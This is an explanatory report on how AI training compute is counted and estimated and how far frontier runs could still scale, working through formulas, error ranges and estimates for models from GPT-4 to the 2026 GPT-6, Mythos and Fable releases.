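# Measuring how much progress remains in scaling up AI training compute

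## What does it mean to say how far along the compute scale AI is?

Modern AI models learn from data through an enormous number of simple arithmetic operations, and the total for one model is its training compute. Developers have raised that total roughly four- or fivefold a year since 2010, and models have grown more capable, so researchers often describe the state of AI as a position on a scale. The scale runs from the training compute of some past model to that of the largest training run that seems possible, with today's leading models somewhere in between. In 2024, Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that maintains a large public database of training compute figures, called compute "the best predictor of broad AI capabilities we have".

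A claim such as "AI is a third of the way along" depends on four choices: which operations to count, which model to start from, where to set the endpoint, and whether to measure in ordinary numbers or powers of ten. For the same three training runs, switching from ordinary numbers to powers of ten can change the result from 0.25% to 35%.

### What training compute counts

The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. Floating-point numbers are a computer's version of scientific notation, with a fixed number of digits scaled by a power of some base. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* gives the everyday definition, in which one FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of such numbers. The European Union's AI Act defines the term more broadly. In the European Commission's online text, *Article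 3* includes any mathematical operation "or assignment" involving floating-point numbers, so on a literal reading even storing a value would count. Comparing models requires further conventions. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its compute figures, counts a multiplication joined to an addition as two FLOP and gives an operation on short, imprecise numbers the same weight as one on long, precise numbers.

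This total is a number of operations, while the FLOP per second that chip makers quote is a speed. The two are easy to confuse because many writers abbreviate FLOP per second as FLOPS. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a model of national competition over AI, likens the total to a stock and the speed to a flow. By Epoch AI's figures, an H100, the Nvidia chip that was standard for training in 2024, performs about 1e15 (a 1 followed by 15 zeros) operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or about 8.6e19 in a day. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took around 2e25 operations, which would have taken a single H100 more than 600 years at that speed.

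Developers therefore use very many chips at once, and they train models in stages. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these stages. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. A language model does this by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), and the result is a base model with broad knowledge but unrefined behavior. Developers then refine it in post-training by training it further on selected examples or by using reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and the training process rewards the better ones. Running the finished model for users is called inference. Each answer uses some compute, and models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer use considerably more.

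Training compute includes pretraining and post-training but not inference. Until about September 2024, how post-training was counted hardly mattered, because most language models had used a hundred times more compute in pretraining, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). It matters more now that developers have found ways to use large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning. The usual figure also excludes experiments done before the final run, which can affect how models compare. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5's final run probably used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but that its development as a whole, including experiments, probably used more. There is also no agreement on whether the figure for a model that learns from text written by a bigger model should include the bigger model's training compute.

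The term "frontier model" has two competing meanings. In its 2024 study of compute growth, Epoch AI used it for any model among the ten largest by training compute at the time of release. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability and sets no compute threshold. Capability is the more useful test for locating AI on a compute scale, since a definition by compute would automatically make the largest models the frontier. The largest models are not always the most capable. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks with less training compute, and Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which used more than three times the compute of GPT-4, did not clearly beat rival companies' best models. "Where AI is" on the scale may therefore mean the position of either the largest run or the best model, and claims about it are clearer when they specify which.

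### Why the scale is logarithmic

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. It also expresses this rate as a doubling every 5.2 months and as 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and 10 to the power of 0.7 is about 5. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes a little over 17 months.

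OpenAI's GPT series shows the pattern in larger steps. Training GPT-2 in 2019 took about 2e21 FLOP. GPT-3 took about 3e23 a year later, 150 times as much, and GPT-4 took 2e25, nearly 70 times as much as GPT-3. Each of these generations used very roughly 100 times the compute of the one before, or two orders of magnitude, but GPT-5 did not continue the trend.

Training compute has grown so quickly that it is very hard to read on an ordinary linear chart. On a metre-long axis from zero to 2e29 FLOP, which Epoch AI thinks developers could reach by 2030, GPT-4 would lie a tenth of a millimetre from the left edge, and GPT-3 and GPT-2 would be too close to zero to see separately. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios. If the metre ran from GPT-2 to 2e29 FLOP on that scale, GPT-3 would fall at 27 centimetres and GPT-4 in the middle.

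The ordinary scale is still the right one for some purposes, such as estimating cost, because developers pay for operations. Nine tenths of the operations in a run of 2e29 FLOP belong to the last order of magnitude, the step up from 2e28. Costs rise more slowly than compute because chips improve. The same dashboard shows training costs growing 3.5-fold a year, while compute grows fivefold. The ordinary scale also shows how small a once-enormous project can become. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one Microsoft site in Atlanta had enough computing power for 23 GPT-4-sized training runs every month.

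### The two formulas

Two quantities describe a position on the logarithmic scale. One is the distance still to go:

**Orders of magnitude remaining = log₁₀(endpoint ÷ current)**

Here "current" is the training compute of today's model and "endpoint" that of the projected future run. The result is the number of tenfold increases that separate them. The other quantity is the part of the journey already behind:

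**Share covered = log₁₀(current ÷ start) ÷ log₁₀(endpoint ÷ start)**

AI's position on the compute scale is the distance from the starting model to today's model, divided by the distance from the starting model to the endpoint.

This example uses three round published figures. The starting point is GPT-4, which was trained with 2e25 FLOP. Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, represents the current model, at about 5e26 FLOP. Its training run is the largest known to Epoch AI, though newer models whose developers publish no figures may have used more. The endpoint is a possible 2030 training run of 2e29 FLOP, which Epoch AI derived in 2024 from likely supplies of power, chips and data and from the delays inside large computing systems.

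Grok 4 used 25 times the compute of GPT-4, or about 1.4 orders of magnitude more. The endpoint is 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, or 4.0 orders of magnitude more. On a logarithmic scale, Grok 4 is therefore 35% of the way from GPT-4 to the endpoint (1.4 divided by 4.0). The remaining increase is a factor of 400, or 2.6 orders of magnitude.

Yet Grok 4 used only 0.25% of the operations in the 2030 run. Both figures are correct, but the 35% is measured on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase counts equally. A reader who hears that AI is a third of the way along, and takes this for an ordinary share, will naturally assume that the largest run could become about three times as big, when the figures allow for 400 times.

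The share has a further weakness, which is that it depends on where one begins.

| Starting model | Training compute (FLOP) | Orders from start to endpoint | Orders covered by Grok 4 | Share covered | Orders remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2e21 | 8.0 | 5.4 | 67% | 2.6 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3e23 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 55% | 2.6 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2e25 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 35% | 2.6 |

Only the starting point differs between the rows; Grok 4 and the endpoint stay the same. An earlier start adds the same length to the distance covered and to the whole distance, which always raises the share covered. Grok 4 is 91% of the way to the endpoint if the scale starts at a single operation, and 82% if it starts at a quadrillion operations (one petaFLOP). Dividing the logarithm of today's compute by the logarithm of the endpoint implicitly sets the starting point at one unit of whatever unit the writer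 uses.

The percentage means little unless the starting point suits a particular question. Epoch AI pointed out that a training run of 2e29 FLOP would exceed GPT-4's compute by the same factor as GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's. GPT-4 is the natural starting point for measuring how much of a second jump of that size has already happened, and the answer is 35%.

The distance remaining is more robust than the share because it doesn't depend on the starting model. Epoch AI rates its figure for GPT-4 as speculative, and an error there would change the share but not the 2.6 orders of magnitude remaining. An error in the figure for Grok 4 would change both, and Epoch AI acknowledges that this figure rests largely on vague public statements from xAI. A different endpoint would also change both. If the largest feasible run were ten times bigger, exactly one more order of magnitude would remain, and if it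 were ten times smaller, one fewer.

### Compute, ability and progress

A figure like 2.6 orders of magnitude describes how much compute developers can still add to a training run, which depends on chips, electricity, data, engineering and money. Companies may decide against a run even if it is feasible. Epoch AI noted that a run of 2e29 FLOP would require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars and did not try to settle whether anyone would make them.

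How much ability the added compute would bring is a separate question from how much compute can be added, though people often treat an answer to one as an answer to the other. Epoch AI compared the step from GPT-4 to 2030 with the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and suggested that the decade might end with advances as drastic as those between the two older models. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a similar way in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He advised people who kept being surprised by AI to "just start counting the OOMs", meaning orders of magnitude, and thought that another jump like the last could well produce models as able as human experts. He also expected large gains from turning chatbots into agents that work on their own. Both arguments assume that a tenfold increase in compute adds about as much ability at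 the top of the scale as it did lower down. That may be true, but the evidence has to come from how models respond to training, since the equal spacing of tenfold increases on a logarithmic chart is only a choice about how to draw it.

The broadest question is how much progress remains from all sources. *International AI Safety Report 2026* names algorithms and data as drivers of progress alongside compute, and cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 2 to 6 each year. On the compute scale, that is 0.3 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, compared with 0.7 for the growth of compute. A count of training operations leaves out gains from algorithms and data, so progress could continue for a long time after training runs stop growing. Progress could also falter well before the endpoint if the last few tenfold increases in compute improved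 performance little and nothing else made up for it.

Ability and training compute have recently moved at different rates. The Epoch AI dashboard also tracks the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the institute derives from many tests. The leading score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The dashboard gives a single growth rate for training compute for the whole period since 2020, a factor of 5 a year.

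## How is the training compute of a model estimated?

Developers of leading AI models seldom publish their training compute figures, so outsiders estimate them in three ways. They calculate the number of operations needed to train a model of known size on a known amount of data, multiply the speed of the chips by the time they ran, or work backward from the model's test scores. The error is a few percent for the best-documented models and can exceed a factor of ten for the worst-documented.

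### Disclosure by the developer

The best evidence of a model's training compute is a figure from the company that trained it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used 3.8e25 FLOP to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B, a language model it released in July 2024. That is almost 50 times the figure for the largest Llama 2 model. The startup Inflection AI announced a figure of 1e25 FLOP for its Inflection-2 model.

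Every published figure for training compute is an approximation, even when it comes from the developer. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, that chip drivers and software optimizations affect how many operations the hardware performs. They also found that developers who report compute often don't explain how they calculated it. A disclosure is more useful when it includes the information needed to check it independently, as Meta's does.

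### Counting operations

A language model consists largely of adjustable numbers called parameters. When a token passes through the model, each parameter typically takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two FLOP. This forward pass produces the model's prediction. During training, a backward pass then works out how to change the parameters to reduce the error. Each layer of the model needs two calculations for this: how the error depends on the layer's own parameters, and how it depends on the layer's inputs, which the preceding layer needs for its own corrections. According to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, each of these calculations costs about as much as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds four FLOP per parameter. The total is six for every parameter and every token:

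**Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

If a model trains on the same text twice, the tokens in that text count twice. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pretrained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times the parameter count times the token count (6 × 4.05e11 × 1.56e13) is 3.8e25 FLOP, which matches Meta's figure.

The formula leaves out part of the computation for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the others in a passage, and this part grows with the length of the passage. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, with about 5% of the training on passages of 131,000 tokens. Erben and colleagues report that a detailed count gives 4.06e25 FLOP, so the simple formula underestimates the total by only about 6%. They recommend a more detailed calculation for any model trained mainly on passages of more than 100,000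 tokens.

Counting all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model can cause a larger error. Many layers of such a model contain a large number of small networks, called experts, and a routing mechanism picks a few of them for each token. The other experts perform no operations on that token. Nearly all the parameters are used at some point in a training run, but the number of operations per token depends only on the parameters that are active for that token.

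The estimate for DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, depends heavily on whether the formula uses active or total parameters. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion parameters in total, 37 billion active parameters per token and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The formula yields 3.3e24 FLOP with the active parameters and 6.0e25 with all of them, which is 18 times as much, an overestimate of 1.3 orders of magnitude. That mistake would rank DeepSeek-V3 above Llama 3.1 405B, although its pretraining took less than a tenth of the compute. It would also put the model over the EU AI Act's threshold of 1e25 FLOP, above which the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities".

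DeepSeek also published its chip time, which can be used to check the compute estimate. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses slightly different assumptions about the model and estimates 2.9e24 FLOP, which would take about 2.5 million chip-hours, compared with the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported.

The total number of parameters is a poor guide to training compute. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, estimates that Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, took 1.7e24 FLOP to train, while Trinity Large, with 400 billion, took 1.3e24. Qwen3-8B took more because all its parameters are active and its developer trained it on twice as many tokens.

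### Counting hardware

For many commercial models, outsiders know neither the number of active parameters nor the amount of data. They may still know something about the chips:

**Training compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × time**

Peak speed is the manufacturer's theoretical maximum, and utilization is the fraction of peak speed that a training run achieves. Utilization is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and some calculations cannot start until others finish. Meta achieved between 38% and 43% with Llama 3.1 405B. Utilization fell from 43% to 41% when the company increased the number of chips from 8,192 to 16,384. Epoch AI considers 30% to 50% typical of large runs.

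OpenAI did not disclose the details of GPT-4's training, so the usual figure of 2e25 FLOP depends on secondhand reports about its hardware. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum essay on the growth of compute, puts the cluster at about 24,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip with a peak speed of about 3e14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At full speed, the cluster would perform 7.2e18 operations per second. Assuming 40% utilization and 90 days of training, or 7.8 million seconds, the calculation is:

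24,000 × 3e14 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.2e25 FLOP

The result is close to the usual figure, but the 40% utilization and 90-day duration are only plausible middle values. Erben and colleagues write that state-of-the-art runs usually last two to four months. Two months at 30% utilization would give 1.1e25 FLOP, and four months at 50% would give 3.7e25. The number of chips is also uncertain. The essay cites rumors and estimates of 20,000 to 25,000 and uses the figure of 24,000 from SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm.

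Number format is another source of error. Chips can use 16-bit, 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers, and they calculate faster with shorter ones. For a run on 100,000 H100s in 2024, the same essay estimates 3e26 FLOP if the developer used 16-bit numbers and about twice as much if it used 8-bit ones. If 4-bit arithmetic doubled the speed again, an estimate based only on the chips and the duration could vary fourfold. Estimates for older models can have the same problem. The developers of MedBERT, a small medical model, reported one week of training on one chip, but Epoch AI estimates that the missing details about number format and chip settings could change the result by a factor of four. The formula based on parameters and tokens avoids this problem because the model needs the same number of multiplications in any number format.

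When developers publish enough to estimate compute both by counting operations and from the hardware used, the two results usually agree fairly well. Erben and colleagues compared them for 23 models in Epoch AI's data and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because a hardware estimate usually requires a guess at utilization. In one analysis of the causes of compute growth, Epoch AI had utilization estimates for only 22 models.

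Erben and colleagues prefer hardware figures for regulation because companies can supply them without revealing a model's design, and cloud providers could help verify them. Hardware figures also cover every operation on the chips, including work that a company might leave out of a count based on parameters. Erben and colleagues still recommend that regulators ask for both hardware figures and parameter-based counts, so that a large discrepancy can alert them to a mistake or an omission.

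### What belongs in the total

Two people with full access to a developer's records could still disagree about a model's total training compute, because they might include different work. For example, developers often build a new model on an old one. Epoch AI adds the compute of the older base model to the new model's total and records later fine-tuning separately. This requires knowing which base model the developer used, and for OpenAI's reasoning model o1, Epoch AI could say only that it was probably a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. An outsider who mistakes a model built on an older one for an entirely new pretraining run will overestimate how much compute grew, and anyone who adds up the totals of several releases may count the same pretraining more than once.

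Compute estimates for reinforcement learning can depend heavily on whether they include the model's practice attempts as well as the updates to its parameters. AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4e13 FLOP to choose each move during training and only about 1e11 to learn from it, so counting only the learning step would miss more than 99% of the compute.

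Erben and colleagues would count those games. They propose including any computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. AlphaGo Zero's moves qualify because they reflected what the program had learned so far and would have been much less useful for training another one. The proposal excludes computation used for synthetic data (text that an AI model writes for reuse in training), failed experiments and abandoned versions.

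An annex to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the AI Act covers what compute developers should count and how. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the Commission includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, so the same model can have two defensible totals, depending on whether the rules applied count that compute.

A published compute figure can leave out much of the work behind a model. DeepSeek's figure of 2.8 million chip-hours for DeepSeek-V3, for example, excludes earlier research and trial runs. Post-training took only 5,000 of those hours, about 0.2%, but it used reasoning examples from another DeepSeek model, R1. An estimate based on DeepSeek-V3's own parameters and tokens does not include the compute used to train R1.

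### What an error does to the scale

Errors in compute estimates are multiplicative, so an error of a given factor is always the same distance on a logarithmic scale. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of three is off by about half an order of magnitude (log₁₀ 3 ≈ 0.48), or six centimetres on the metre-long axis from GPT-2 to a run of 2e29 FLOP.

If Grok 4's true training compute were three times the estimate, 2.1 orders of magnitude would remain to that endpoint instead of 2.6, and Grok 4 would have covered 47% of the distance from GPT-4. If it were a third of the estimate, 3.1 orders of magnitude would remain, and Grok 4 would have covered 23% of the distance.

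Epoch AI gives each training compute estimate in its database a confidence grade, which corresponds to a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The last column of the table converts the possible error into time, using the recent growth rate of fivefold a year.

| Epoch AI's grade | Possible error in either direction | Orders of magnitude | Equivalent growth in frontier compute |
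|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | 0.5 | 8 months |
| Likely | 10 times | 1.0 | 17 months |
| Speculative | 31 times | 1.5 | 26 months |

An estimate still gets the top grade if utilization is the only guess, because the usual range of 30% to 50% is narrow. GPT-4's "speculative" grade may overstate the uncertainty in its compute, because the grades in the table also cover a model's parameters and data and reflect whichever of the three figures is least certain. In a separate list of large models, Epoch AI grades the same compute estimate "low-precision" and reserves "speculative" for weaker ones.

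Errors in these estimates matter little when comparing models trained with very different amounts of compute. An error of half an order of magnitude is small next to the increase of four orders of magnitude from GPT-2 to GPT-4. But for models of the same generation, the error can easily be larger than the gap. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 2.1e25 FLOP and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at 1.6e25, a difference of 0.12 orders of magnitude, which is too small to tell which model took more compute to train.

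### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

Anthropic did not publish the size of Claude 3 Opus or details of the chips that trained it, so Epoch AI estimated its training compute from its scores on benchmarks, which are standardized tests for AI models. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve relating score to training compute, using models whose compute is known. It then used each curve to find the compute corresponding to Claude 3 Opus's score, and took the median across all the benchmarks.

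Epoch AI tested the method on models with known compute, leaving each one out of the fit in turn. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was 2.6e25 FLOP, while the true figure was 3.8e25. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2, an earlier and unusually efficient model, was 4.6 times the true figure.

The error for DeepSeek-V2 points to a general weakness. Better training methods raise a model's scores without raising its compute, so the curves give too high an estimate. Epoch AI tried to limit the problem by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It did not use the curves for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which Google released later than the other models, because training methods had improved by then and the estimate would probably have been too high. It also excluded reasoning models such as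 o1, whose scores partly reflect the extra compute they use when they answer.

A compute estimate inferred from benchmark scores cannot help test whether compute predicts ability, even if the estimate is accurate. Suppose a researcher plots benchmark scores against training compute and includes Claude 3 Opus at 1.6e25 FLOP. The point will lie close to the general trend because Epoch AI used that trend to estimate the model's compute. If Anthropic had in fact needed only a third as much compute, thanks to better data or methods, the plot would hide evidence that could weaken the case for the relationship. Each additional model estimated this way makes the link between compute and ability look stronger without adding any information about it. Epoch AI therefore tells researchers to leave such estimates out when they study compute and benchmarks, and it records the estimation method for each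 model so that they can.

Choosing models by their scores creates a subtler bias. To find models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP, Epoch AI reviewed the releases of the best-equipped companies directly, but it found candidates from less prominent developers partly by searching benchmark rankings for high scores. This approach could easily miss a model from a less prominent developer that used a lot of compute but performed badly. Leaving out such models would make compute look like a better predictor of ability than it is.

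### How much is missing for recent models

Costa's (2026) audit in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* found that public data from August 2026 rarely included both compute and ability figures for the same model. Costa did the audit after finding that the data could not support a planned forecast of AI milestones without strong extra assumptions. It covered 62 AI systems released by August 12, 2026: 27 closed systems, whose developers keep the parameters private, and 35 open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download. Costa checked whether each system had an estimate of training compute, mostly from Epoch AI's data, and a time horizon from the evaluation organization METR. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes half the time.

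All 35 open-weight systems in the sample had a compute estimate, but none had a METR time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 had a time horizon, but 19 had no compute estimate, including every closed system from 2026. Only seven of the 62 systems had both figures.

Costa drew a line through data points for seven systems but warned against reading it as a law, because the systems cluster in time and the data cannot separate the effect of compute from the effects of better algorithms, more data or longer reasoning. Whether a compute figure exists for a system depends on the developer, the date and whether the model is open, so the systems with known compute may differ systematically from the rest.

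The ability figures also have problems. METR supplied 52 of the 71 main measurements in the audit, so any flaw in its tasks or procedures could affect many of them at once. METR also revised its test. Costa compared seven systems measured on both versions and found that when the time horizon doubled on the old version, it grew by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. A forecaster who joined the two series without adjusting for this difference could mistake part of it for faster progress.

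Costa chose the systems for their relevance to forecasting rather than trying to list every release, so the proportions describe only this sample. The audit also covers only public evidence, and developers know much more about their own models. For outsiders, training compute is hardest to estimate for the closed models of 2026, even though METR has measured the abilities of many of them.

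## Where do the leading models of 2026 stand?

Epoch AI lists the training run for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known. The best-known models of late 2026 are newer: OpenAI's GPT-6 family and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Mythos and Fable are two versions of Anthropic's top model, and Fable has stronger safeguards and is open to any customer. Neither company has published a compute figure for any of these models. Outside estimates range from about 3e26 to more than 1e27 FLOP, and in December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 1e26. A model trained with 1e26 FLOP is 3.3 orders of magnitude below the endpoint of 2e29 FLOP, and one trained with 1.3e27 is 2.2 below it.

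### From GPT-4 to Grok 4

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 was trained with 2.1e25 FLOP and GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, with 6.4e25. That is a threefold increase, or half an order of magnitude. The GPT-4.5 figure is less certain because it is inferred from benchmark scores. That method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which gives a range of 2.9e25 to 1.4e26. The true figure may well lie in the upper part of this range, because the method underestimates the compute of a model that scores poorly for its size, and many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing, according to Transformer's autumn 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

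xAI released Grok 3 in the same month. Epoch AI's estimate for it is 4.6e26 FLOP, seven times the figure for GPT-4.5, and rests on xAI's hardware, the training time and the company's public statements. Grok 3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data above 1e26.

Epoch AI based its estimate for Grok 4 on Grok 3's training. It made an assumption about how far xAI had scaled that training up and arrived at 246 million H100-hours, worth about $490 million. At the H100's 16-bit peak of 1e15 operations per second, those hours could supply at most 8.9e26 FLOP, so the estimated total of 5e26 would require 56% utilization, which is above the usual range. Perhaps xAI did some of the work in faster 8-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilization and 16 bits throughout, the total would be 3.5e26. The estimates for Grok 3 and Grok 4 differ by less than a tenth, which is too little to tell which model took more compute.

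Epoch AI had less information about Anthropic's 2025 models. It estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.4e25 FLOP to train (range 1.1e25 to 1.0e26), based on the company's statement that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars. It estimated 1.5e26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4 but labeled that figure speculative. Because Opus is larger than Sonnet, Epoch AI reasoned upward from the Sonnet models and allowed for the possibility that Anthropic had matched the scale of GPT-4.5 or Grok 3. It thought the true figure was probably between 5e25 and 2e26 FLOP.

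### A hardware estimate for GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it said it had trained the model at its Stargate site in Texas on more than 100,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI training. OpenAI did not name the chip, according to Soha's Vietnamese news report *CEO NVIDIA Jensen Huang chúc mừng OpenAI, nói AGI đã đến*. Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, identified the hardware in a post as "~100K+ NVIDIA Grace Blackwell NVLink72".

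Huang must have meant 100,000 GPUs housed in NVLink72 systems, each of which joins 72 GPUs in one rack. This agrees with OpenAI's own statement and with the reading in TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares ‘AGI has arrived’*. Soha took him to mean 100,000 whole systems, which would be 7.2 million GPUs. At 140 kilowatts per rack, the figure Infobae gives, they would draw 14 gigawatts, but OpenAI's entire computing capacity at the end of 2025 was 1.9 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

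A Grace Blackwell GPU has a peak speed of about 2.5e15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Assuming 40% utilization and 100 days of training, or 8.64 million seconds, the calculation is:

100,000 × 2.5e15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 9e26 FLOP

The number of GPUs comes from OpenAI and the chip family from Nvidia, but the utilization is an assumption taken from the usual range. The duration is only slightly better supported, because Infobae reports 90 to 120 days without giving a source. Infobae's cost estimate of $500 million to $1 billion isn't independent evidence for the duration, since it is the same number of days multiplied by 100,000 GPUs and a rental price of $2.50 to $3.50 an hour.

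With 90 days at 30% utilization, the total would be 5.8e26 FLOP, and with 120 days at 50%, it would be 1.3e27. If OpenAI used 8-bit arithmetic, which runs twice as fast on these chips, the upper figure would double to 2.6e27. The total could also be well below 5.8e26, because nobody outside the company knows whether it used all 100,000 GPUs for this model throughout. Part of the time may have gone to reinforcement learning, where chips run far below their peak speed while the model generates long attempts. The estimate could easily be off by a factor of three in either direction.

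Even so, 9e26 FLOP is close to 1e27. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer in 2025 that a 1e27 FLOP run would need at least 200,000 GPUs, and that he expected no pretraining run of that size before 2027. OpenAI's cluster was large enough, since its 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs equal 250,000 H100s in peak speed. GPT-5, for which OpenAI relied more on reinforcement learning, would have needed 1e27 FLOP to continue the hundredfold increases in compute between earlier GPT models. On the central estimate, GPT-6 Astra used about 40 times as much compute as GPT-4, which is still less than the old pattern implied for GPT-5.

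### Estimates for Mythos 5

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, estimated before Anthropic's disclosure that Mythos 5 had probably taken about 1.3e27 FLOP. Nesov had no inside information about the run. The figure belongs to a hypothetical model with 10 trillion parameters, roughly the largest that the server racks of 2026 could run at a speed users would accept. About an eighth of the parameters, or 1.3 trillion, would be active for each token. With 120 training tokens for every active parameter, which makes 156 trillion tokens, the usual formula gives nearly the same total:

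6 × 1.3e12 × 1.56e14 ≈ 1.2e27 FLOP

This is an estimate of what a company with Anthropic's hardware would sensibly train. It could be wrong if Anthropic built a smaller model than its hardware allowed or needed fewer tokens per parameter.

### Anthropic's disclosure

Outsiders got a chance to check such reasoning on December 4, 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss in response to a similar release by OpenAI. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, mainly discusses which measure companies should use if they agree to limit the pace of AI development. He also states that Anthropic's models had for the most part used no more than 1e26 FLOP, and that "[i]n many cases they used considerably less". backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, brought this statement to LessWrong the next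 day. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made the same point on X and confirmed that the figure includes post-training.

McCandlish's claim is narrower than some reports of it. It puts most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 below 1e26, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". A minority could be above 1e26, and Anthropic's releases that year included small models such as Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 as well as its largest. The claim doesn't cover models that the company kept for internal use. It means that some frontier-setting models fell below 1e26, but not that all or even most of them did. A heading in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure, goes further, stating that the Claude models pushing the frontier mostly stayed below 1e26.

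Mythos and Fable may therefore have taken more than 1e26 FLOP to train. Nesov made this argument in a reply to backslashN, and thought that Opus 5.5 probably did too. The models below 1e26 would probably include Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly 5.0. However, the statement doesn't prove that Mythos and Fable exceeded 1e26, and another of Kaplan's remarks makes a low figure less surprising than it once would have been. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks that a developer could remain at the frontier without ever exceeding 1e26 FLOP in a single run, even with no limit on the speed of its research, because better algorithms now account for most of the growth in ability.

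The disclosure exposed an error in Nesov's earlier estimates. Nesov had put the first Opus 4 models at 3e26 FLOP, assuming 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per active parameter. The new guess is 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per active parameter, which gives 7.3e25 FLOP, about a quarter of the old figure. Dividing the old Mythos 5 estimate of 1.3e27 FLOP by four as well gives a little over 3e26, which is about what Nesov now supposes for Fable 5, the generally available counterpart of Mythos 5. If that is right, Anthropic's largest released model took less compute than Grok 4.

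Nesov had assumed that Anthropic trained in 8-bit arithmetic but now thinks 16-bit is more likely, which explains part of the revision. The difference is greatest for the model that Anthropic plans to begin pretraining in January 2027, for which Nesov's estimate fell from 6e27 FLOP to about 1.5e27. Nvidia's new Rubin chips run 4.4 times as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so chips that could perform 6e27 operations in 8-bit would perform about 1.4e27 in 16-bit in the same time. Nearly all of the drop of 0.6 orders of magnitude therefore comes from the change of format, rather than from expecting Anthropic to use fewer chips.

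Most Claude models took little compute to train even though Anthropic had plenty of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had access to computing power equal to 1.2 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 1.7 million. At 40% utilization, that fleet could complete 1e26 FLOP in about two and a half days, but Anthropic needed most of it for other work. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and training. At OpenAI, for which Epoch AI has better figures, about half of all compute in 2025 went to serving users, and in 2024 most research compute went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs.

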